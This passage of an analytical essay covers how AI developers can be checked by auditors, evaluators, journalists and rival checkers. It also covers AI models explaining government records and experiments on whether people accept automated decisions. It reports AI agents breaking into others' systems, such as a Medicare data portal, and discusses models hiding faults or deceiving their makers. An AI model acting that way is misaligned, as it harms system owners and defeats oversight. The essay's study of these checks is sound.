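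Several American proposals would combine private expertise with public power. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should set the results companies must achieve and license private firms to check whether they do. Kornbluh reports that a plan commissioned by California's governor would have state-licensed auditors watch the largest developers continuously. A bill in Congress would instead let the government assign testers, who would check models before release or wide internal use.

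The choice between licensing and assignment matters because companies that can choose among licensed firms will give more business to the lenient ones, as happened when banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 crash. Assignment removes this incentive to be lenient. Under either plan, inspectors would also need to repeat some of the checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

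### What companies admit and what gets out anyway

The public also learns about AI from the companies themselves. Many of the incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's systems became public because the companies disclosed them. They deserve some credit for that, but a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses when. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the officials responsible for the portal could not investigate, warn anybody or decide for themselves how serious the breach was.

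The EU's rules would make such a delay harder to defend. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay, and the code of practice that OpenAI signed sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the five days start when the company learns of the incident, so the deadline would not have helped with the break-in that Anthropic took seven months to notice.

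Companies tend to be franker when the law punishes them for misleading people. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which warns investors that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the company's lawyers have a strong reason to include damaging admissions. Citizens can read the prospectus too, but they have no similar right to sue if a safety report misleads them.

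Employees know things that their companies don't disclose, and some resign so they can speak publicly. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. The news site Vox reported on the agreements, and OpenAI dropped them within days. His willingness to lose the money is strong evidence that he was sincere, but not that his forecasts were correct. Former employees may also have seen only part of the company, and they usually cannot publish the documents that would confirm or refute their claims. A 2025 California law protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, so they can speak up without resigning.

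Journalists can connect these sources and ask for a response. Dominic Gates, a reporter at The Seattle Times, found engineers who understood the MCAS software and were willing to talk. In March 2019 he asked Boeing and the FAA about its faulty safety assessment. Four days later, before he had published the story, the Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed. Reporters who cover AI also have such sources, but those sources can't explain what a model is doing if nobody inside the company understands it.

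### Who checks the checkers

An objection to all these arrangements is that each checker seems to need another. The Comptroller checked the city department, but somebody would have to check the Comptroller, and so on without end.

The chain of checkers can end if each step is easier to check than the one before. Few people can tell whether a model would deceive its makers. More people could assess whether Apollo Research's tests were sensible. Almost anyone can understand that OpenAI refused to confirm a finding, or that an evaluator was paid by the company it was assessing. So evaluators' right to report on their working conditions, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", is useful even to people who will never read the technical results.

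Rival checkers with opposed interests offer another way out, because people can learn from them without fully trusting either. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 AI models are dangerous. A checker close to the industry approves 95% of the safe models and 60% of the dangerous ones. A hostile checker approves only 60% of the safe ones and 5% of the dangerous ones. Both would be poor guides alone. But together they approve 900 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 513 safe models and 100 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 3 dangerous ones, so a model that passes both has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. The other results follow in the same way:

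| Checker close to the industry | Hostile checker | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 0.6% |
| Objects | Approves | 7% |
| Approves | Objects | 14% |
| Objects | Objects | 68% |

People who know nothing about AI could use this table, provided that they know roughly how biased each checker is. They learn most when the checkers agree, because one of them has gone against its bias. When the checkers disagree, as they do on about 430 of the 1,000 models, the chance that a model is dangerous stays fairly close to the original 10%. The calculation assumes that the checkers make their mistakes independently. If a model can hide a fault from both, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

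*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, shows that even a naive decision-maker can reach the right decision if the parties supplying the information have sufficiently opposed interests, know the facts, and cannot lie without being caught. A trial with good lawyers on both sides comes close to meeting these conditions.

AI companies have opposed interests but lack the facts about one another's models. OpenAI would be highly motivated to find mistakes in Anthropic's risk report, but METR reports that Anthropic removed evidence because it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators, who do see such evidence, are not really rivals. METR works with both companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also covers Google and Meta, so a blind spot at METR could affect the assessment of four of the largest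 developers.

Governments could create a rival evaluator without giving companies each other's secrets. Transluce already has to send its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require every evaluator to send its unredacted findings to a second evaluator, chosen by a regulator and bound to secrecy. The second evaluator would publish only whether the evidence supported the first one's conclusion.

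## Using AI to explain and check AI

Tribunals, auditors and evaluators are short of people with the time and skill to check complicated systems. AI models read quickly and cheaply, so they might do some of the checking, or explain decisions to people who would otherwise have to take an expert's word. AI could then make government easier to follow as well as harder. Caputo (2026) makes the fullest case for this possibility in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*.

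### Lowering the cost of understanding

Governments need experts to deal with new technology, but the more they rely on experts, the less judges, legislators and voters can tell whether officials are acting well. Caputo traces this problem in the United States to 1887, when Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railways. During deliberations on a 1984 air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

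Lawmakers and courts have responded in three waves, which Caputo calls settlements. Each wave gave judges more procedure to check in place of the science, and the paperwork grew. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in its limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

The fourth settlement would use AI to make all this easier to understand. It depends on the uncertain prediction that the cost of overseeing government will grow more slowly than the complexity of what government does. Caputo expects this because checking an answer usually takes less work than finding it, and because auditors can reuse a good test on many cases. He accepts that if the cost of audits rises in step with complexity, his proposal will just add another layer of paperwork.

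How AI can help depends on the type of decision. Most decisions on benefit claims apply set criteria to one person's facts, and offices often send a standard letter when they refuse a claim. AI could cheaply write a letter that instead names the finding behind the refusal and the evidence that would help on appeal. For technical rules, such as pollution limits, AI could explain the evidence in plain language and point out the assumptions behind a conclusion, although it cannot remove scientific uncertainty.

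Other decisions mainly trade one value against another, such as privacy against security. Caputo concedes that these must be made democratically, which no technical system can do, however capable. AI should only set out the options and who would gain or lose from each. Otherwise officials could pass off a political choice as the result of a neutral calculation.

The types overlap, though. If parliament is vague about how ill someone must be to get disability support, a model that handles every claim will in effect set the threshold.

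Caputo also proposes three changes to the law. Agencies would have to add a dossier on each important AI system to the record that courts review. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, its training data, its test results for different groups, every later change, and anything the supplier kept secret. An update that noticeably changed who gets a benefit, or why, would require public notice and an explanation. Judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had put its system through independent audits that met set standards, but challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw. Audits would continue after launch, and a central office would examine the systems with the highest stakes.

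This would reward agencies for being open, which American law now does rather badly. But judges can only safely defer to audits that are good. For example, courts that deferred to New York City's checks of its hiring audits would have missed most of the potential problems the State Comptroller found.

### A citizens' group reads 5,000 pages

Suppose an environment agency proposes a limit on dust from 40 cement works. It rejected a stricter limit because the better filters needed to meet it would be too expensive. The record behind the proposal is 5,000 pages long. At two minutes a page, a volunteer from a local residents' group would need about 167 hours to read it, or four weeks of full-time work. The group instead gives the record to an AI model and asks which assumptions matter most.

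The model cites page 3,412, where the agency assumes the filters last five years. They would cost €80 million in total, or €16 million a year. The agency expects them to prevent four deaths a year and values preventing each one at €3 million, a benefit of €12 million a year. On these figures, the filters cost more than the benefit they provide. But the model also cites a manufacturer's test on page 4,120, in which the filters lasted ten years. That would halve the annual cost to €8 million and reverse the conclusion.

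The residents can check a lot of this themselves. They can open both pages, see whether the figures are there and redo the arithmetic. If the model made up a page, they will know within a minute. They can also see that €3 million per death prevented is a value judgement. At €5 million, the benefit would be €20 million, and the stricter limit would make sense even if the filters lasted only five years.

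They have to take other things on trust. The model may have missed a passage on another page explaining that cement dust wears filters out faster. Searching for "filter" would help, though the passage might use another word. They would need an engineer to judge the manufacturer's test and an epidemiologist to judge the estimate of four deaths a year. The model may also have overlooked a more important assumption.

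The residents can act before settling these points. Where agencies must answer significant objections, as in the United States, the residents can ask why the agency assumed five years. They can also ask an engineer one question that takes an hour to answer, though they could never have paid her to read 5,000 pages.

All of this works because people wrote the record, and readers can check whether a page contains a figure. If a neural network had chosen the dust limit, there would be no page 3,412 to check. An AI model could still describe how the network behaves, but neither that description nor Caputo's dossier would explain a particular decision. AI will therefore probably help the public more with complicated things people have written than with neural networks.

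### Whether explanations inform people or only reassure them

There is good evidence that AI can make difficult texts easier to understand, though the average gain is modest. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google study that randomly gave 4,563 people either original texts or versions simplified by Google's own model. Readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for medical research and 3.5 for legal texts. Readers of the simplified versions were also more confident, although they still got more than half the answers wrong.

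The effect was larger for hospital letters, but the study design was weaker. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports a median comprehension score of 4 for an AI-written letter and 2 for an ordinary one among 341 adults. The scores were 4 and 3 among 791 medical and nursing students. The researchers divided people by whether their age was odd or even, which is not quite random assignment.

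Explaining an AI system's own output is harder. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people felt they understood charts about AI predictions better, and trusted them more, when the charts came with an AI explanation. But people rated their own understanding, so the experiment can't show whether they understood more. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then its explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. However, AI explanations produced the best results on questions from the American law school entrance test, so the effect depends on the task.

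The form of the explanation seems to matter too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested ways of telling people what would have changed a result. Only explanations that gave a range of values significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and their trust in it. A welfare office should perhaps write that any specialist appointment in the past six months would have been enough, rather than name one specific date.

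An explanation can also be useful even if it does not accurately describe what happened inside the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to guess its answer to a slightly different one. Their guesses were more accurate, and they were more confident in them, after they read the model's explanation. Such an explanation would help a claimant plan her next application, but it would not prove to a tribunal why the office refused her last one.

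A fluent explanation may persuade people to accept an AI's answer when they ought to be checking it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI fact-checker with the source documents one click away. They accepted its wrong verdicts 36% of the time, and written explanations did not significantly change that rate. The explanations did lead people to check less, with 55% to 57% opening every document, compared with 83% of those who got no explanation. People who trusted the system more relied less on the documents and were more likely to follow its advice.

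Citations therefore protect people best when the source text sits beside the claim. In earlier experiments that gave only links, 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. But an agency's chatbot could cite every page correctly and still mislead people by dwelling on a rule's benefits and playing down its costs. Caputo would require agencies to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them, have an independent body sample the chatbot's answers, and let people sue over biased ones. The residents could also ask a different model to argue against the agency.

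### Whether one model can find another's errors

Researchers have mostly tested AI checkers on scientific papers, which are shorter than a rule-making record but raise similar problems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure. This limits how much such checkers can help the residents, because an agency may well mislead them by leaving something out. The best system also made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of its comments on anything other than the planted errors were right.

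Newer models do better, but they still miss a lot. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the known issues in 200 papers, and every issue in 46% of the papers. Eleven models together found 645 of the 717 issues. The average model caught half of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the places where the prose claimed too much. Officials can easily make that kind of mistake when they summarise evidence.

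Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a leading model working alone found just over half of the errors in 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science.

The choice of AI checker makes a large difference. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers. When they asked for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, one leading model caught about 60% of the errors and another 12%. A system they built themselves, which had to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. Its advantage disappeared on machine learning papers, which the models seemed to know already. Few citizens could tell which model to choose, so relying on an AI explainer brings back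 the old problem of a layperson choosing between experts.

Asking several models is the natural remedy, but models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related. If φ is the average correlation between two models' mistakes, k models are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many models of this kind someone adds, the total cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

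Models can also share mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, tend to share more errors.

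The residents should therefore use several models to collect possible problems, not to vote on them. If one model in five notices the assumption about the filters, a vote would discard it, but a person can open page 3,412 and see that the model is right. This is why pooling raised the number of errors found in Litvak's test from 71 to 93. The method only works for claims that people can check easily, and it cannot find problems that every model misses. How often every model misses a problem depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while at least one model was right on each of 130 graduate science questions.

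### Who controls the explainer, and who can afford a better one

If citizens understand government only through AI models, the companies that make the models gain power over what citizens notice. The same company might supply both a ministry's scoring system and the chatbot that explains the system's decisions. Citizens can limit this dependence by using an explainer that the agency did not choose, and by having it find passages that they then judge themselves. Governments can write audit rights into contracts and make sure they can change suppliers. Caputo suggests that governments may have to build their own systems for the most important functions.

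Wealthier groups will also buy more checking. Caputo replies that companies can already pay lawyers and scientists to read everything, so ordinary people have more to gain from cheap AI that reads for them. Prices so far support his argument. In Litvak's test, the best general model found 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, while a specialist service found 57 for about $50. But the specialist service also found errors that the others missed, so a company that could pay for everything would still find a few more.

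Acting on an error takes much more work than finding one. The cement companies can hire an engineer to defend the five-year assumption and a lawyer to take the agency to court. They could also use AI to send the agency thousands of differently worded objections. Caputo would let agencies use AI to group comments by issue and check that each comment comes from a real person. This would help the residents if an issue raised by only one person still gets an answer. Somebody would have to check that the grouping had not merged the residents' question about filters into a general complaint about dust.

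## What people accept as legitimate: experiments and citizens' juries

Philosophers who discuss what citizens could accept usually rely on imagined citizens, but other researchers ask real people. Some run survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read slightly different accounts of a decision and then rate it. Others organise citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear expert witnesses for several days, discuss a question and vote.

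These studies measure perceived legitimacy, which a government can have without ruling rightfully. People may accept a benefits system because nobody has told them that it wrongly refuses sick people, or reject a fair one because they dislike computers. Many also don't know how they can challenge a decision. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents for the national data protection authority. Nearly two in five did not know that they can ask for a human to step in when an automated system makes an important decision about them.

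The studies still bear on the argument, because a claim about what people can accept is partly a prediction. If a government must justify an opaque system in terms that the people subject to it could accept, it matters whether well-informed people do accept such systems when they know the drawbacks. Rejection is weaker evidence, since people can reject something for bad reasons. Governments also have a practical interest in the answer, because people are more likely to obey the law and cooperate with officials when they think the procedures are fair, as Henning and Langenbach (2024) point out in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*.

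### Access to the algorithm or reasons for the decision

A government that wants people to trust its software can open the software to inspection or explain the software's decisions. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested these separately, using one scenario about a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and another about suspected welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and it also raised trust in the official who handled the case. The effects differed between the two scenarios, so a ministry cannot assume that what works for visas will work for fraud investigations.

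*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanation raised trust again, but this time access mattered too. Two studies are not enough to tell whether the difference comes from the country or from something else, such as who took part.

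In a working paper, the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found a similar preference for reasons in political decisions that didn't involve computers. People accept decisions about their everyday lives more readily when they learn the reasons, even if politicians decide behind closed doors and explain themselves carefully afterwards. Opening the whole process increased acceptance further only if people saw politicians arguing respectfully and rationally, which often doesn't happen in real meetings.

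De Fine Licht's doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?* (2014), contains five experiments, and in some of them openness made people less accepting of decisions, most clearly when the decisions concerned life and death. For example, a hospital board that publicly debates which patients to leave untreated may upset people who would have accepted a short statement of its reasons.

In one of the five experiments, which had 1,099 participants, the actual openness of a process had no direct effect on whether people accepted the result. According to de Fine Licht, in *Transparency actually*, people who thought a process was open judged it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But their impression of openness came largely from cues, such as statements by outsiders, and much less from how open the process was.

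### What a letter from the authorities should contain

Henning and Langenbach tested reasons in more detail, with 4,250 people who matched the German population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Some participants read letters signed by an official, and others read that the decision was entirely automated.

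The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, one letter told the mother only that there was no place for her child. Another added that the office had followed the "applicable regulations", and a third listed the general criteria. The most specific letters told her either that the centres she had chosen were full or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

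Participants rated the fairness of each decision on a seven-point scale. The table uses Henning and Langenbach's statistical estimates to show how far each kind of letter scored above or below a human decision without reasons.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
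| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| Why this applicant got this result | +0.82 | +0.64 |

People preferred human decisions to automated ones, whatever the decision letter contained. But they rated an automated decision with a specific reason well above a human decision with none, and specific reasons narrowed the gap in ratings between human and automated decisions from 0.58 to about 0.2. A welfare office that now sends standard refusals could perhaps gain more by giving specific reasons than by keeping a person in charge of writing the letters.

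The "applicable regulations" row is less encouraging. Officials must always follow the applicable regulations, so the sentence gives the mother no information, yet it raised ratings by 0.4 for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones. When an official decided the student's application, participants rated this sentence about as highly as the specific reasons.

Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves, and software made none of the decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would notice a false reason. If a model refused a woman's claim because of her postcode, but the office's refusal letter cited an old medical letter, she would probably find the refusal letter fairer than one that gave no reason.

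Dutch researchers found much the same with a working imitation of software that the police use to give the public recommendations. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) report two experiments, with 717 and 1,005 people, in which any kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. They suggest that people may be responding to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation says. That is a reasonable response to a person who takes the trouble to explain, but software can produce an explanation for every decision with almost no effort.

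### Two juries choose between accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, 36 members of the public, half in Manchester and half in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should provide explanations if this made them less accurate. The organisers chose jurors who roughly matched the English population and paid each £500 (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). For each of four uses of AI, the jurors chose between a system that was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained, one that was as accurate as the expert and partly explained, and one that was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

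| Use | Less accurate, full explanation | As accurate, partial explanation | More accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. Large majorities still chose the unexplained system for the stroke and kidney decisions. One juror wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors reasoned that accuracy saves lives and that stroke patients rarely ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis.

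For hiring and criminal justice, jurors wanted AI decisions explained so that applicants and offenders could do better next time and people could spot bias in the data. Some doubted that software could judge whether someone would reoffend. Others thought human decisions were biased too and that AI might correct them.

The votes are strong evidence against the view that no informed person could accept an unexplained decision. They also fit the idea that people need reasons most when the state punishes someone. But the lottery comparison holds only for the patient who gets the kidney. A patient who keeps being passed over might well want to know why, and one juror worried that the data would favour people already in better health. The majority also cannot speak for everyone, since ten of the 36 thought it at least fairly important for a stroke patient to get an explanation.

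Disability benefits were not among the four uses. The decision to refuse a claim depends on medical facts, as a diagnosis does, but the claimant and the benefits office may want different outcomes, and the claimant needs to know the reason in order to appeal.

The choice of witnesses may have exaggerated the contrast between the medical cases and the other two. In the medical cases, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they were recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. A witness whom software had wrongly rejected for a job might have changed some votes. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment, where the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one.

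The researchers set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, and van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple, explainable model is sometimes just as accurate. Some surveys have the opposite problem because they leave out the choice. In one that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them how much accuracy they would give up for it.

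### AI compared with politicians, officials and experts

According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), a quarter of Europeans surveyed that year said they would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions. Some of them may have been expressing dissatisfaction with politicians more than confidence in AI.

Experiments that describe particular arrangements have found less enthusiasm. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) asked Germans about AI in EU politics and measured input, throughput and output legitimacy. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), participants considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers overall, accepted it more readily when it supported humans, and consistently considered fully autonomous AI illegitimate.

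A survey by König suggests that acceptance of AI in politics depends on what people think democracy is. Acceptance was higher only among people who accept any method that satisfies public preferences. It may also depend on who is in power. *Ad Machina*, an experiment with about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024, started from the hypothesis that people prefer officials from their own party to AI, but prefer AI to officials from the other party. If so, a question about "politicians" in general combines two opposite preferences.

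AI is more comparable to unelected experts than to politicians. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which Bertsou and colleagues compare rule by experts with rule by AI. Both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but Bertsou and colleagues argue that AI can make it harder to understand and question public decisions and to hold anyone accountable for them. People who accept an independent central bank may therefore not accept an AI system in its place.

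### When people hear about the drawbacks

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to the benefits and risks of government AI. They showed 1,198 people in Britain three short accounts of government work, on taxes, welfare and bail. Some accounts described how people do the work now. Others described AI doing it faster and better, and some of these added a paragraph saying that nobody could easily see how the AI reached its decisions, challenge them, or stop using it.

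Reading only about the benefits raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised their average score for loss of control from 4.14 to about 4.5. Among people who read about any one of the three drawbacks, that score rose to about 5.4, trust fell below the level for human officials, and between 66% and 71% wanted the government to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible "failure by success", in which governments win support with quick results, use AI more widely, and lose that support once people understand what they have given up. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot test it because it did not follow anyone over time. Reading a paragraph about a drawback also doesn't necessarily teach people how common or serious it is. A paragraph about corrupt tax inspectors would probably reduce trust in human officials too.

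### Whether safeguards raise acceptance

Wuttke and colleagues told people that a safeguard was missing, while other researchers have described safeguards that were present. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much of a decision people left to a machine in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Henning and Langenbach cite that study as evidence that more human oversight can make automated decisions seem fairer, and another study as evidence that a right to a hearing can do the same.

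Human oversight may not deserve the acceptance it brings, because reviewers often fail to notice a machine's mistakes. A government could gain that acceptance by adding a reviewer who catches almost none of them.

De Fine Licht's experiment suggests that an auditor or regulator who vouches for a system would raise acceptance too, since outside statements shaped people's impressions more than actual openness did. It also implies that a careless auditor's approval might work about as well as a careful one's. General promises seem to do little to raise trust. In one study in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, information about AI ethics hardly changed people's trust, and their existing views on privacy, AI and the government predicted their answers better.

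### What changes from one case to another

People's acceptance of automation clearly depends on the type of task. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions to human ones in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. Catching an offence is a different task from predicting one, which may explain why people preferred automated law enforcement while the British jurors were cautious about criminal justice. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a Japanese study in which people trusted government chatbots more with simple, structured services.

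High stakes affect acceptance in different ways. Because the stakes were high, British jurors chose accuracy for strokes but explanation for criminal justice, and de Fine Licht's participants turned against openness. Differences between countries are harder to establish, because researchers in Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and China mostly used different scenarios and questions.

People also judge decisions partly by whether they like the result. In the German experiment, parents rated the daycare refusal about 0.15 points lower than people without children did, though being a parent made no clear difference in the other two cases. The effect is small, but none of these parents had lost a daycare place.

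A democracy needs people to accept decisions that go against them. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested one way to encourage this with 181 people. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and a visual display showed them alongside predicted support for each policy. Every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and understood other people's views better. Helping people understand their fellow citizens may do more for acceptance than explaining the software.

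### What an accepted letter can hide

Most participants in these studies had nothing to lose and little time to think. Half of the people in the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues finished the survey, including its three stories, within six and a half minutes. Reading one paragraph about AI changed their trust in the entire government by half a point, and an opinion that shifts so easily may shift back. A real claimant lives with a refusal for months, compares it with her neighbours' letters and may hear on the news that the office has made mistakes. The jurors had five days, which makes their votes better evidence of considered opinion, but they were choosing systems for other people too.

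A welfare office could run a more useful experiment on its letters by looking at who appeals. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. With a clear letter, 50 of the wrongly refused and 45 of the rightly refused appeal. With a soothing letter, only 10 of the wrongly refused and 18 of the rightly refused do. The soothing letter looks much more acceptable because it produces 28 appeals instead of 95, but it leaves 90 people without money they are owed, compared with 50 for the clear letter. An office that chose its letters by how fair people thought they were might easily pick the soothing one.
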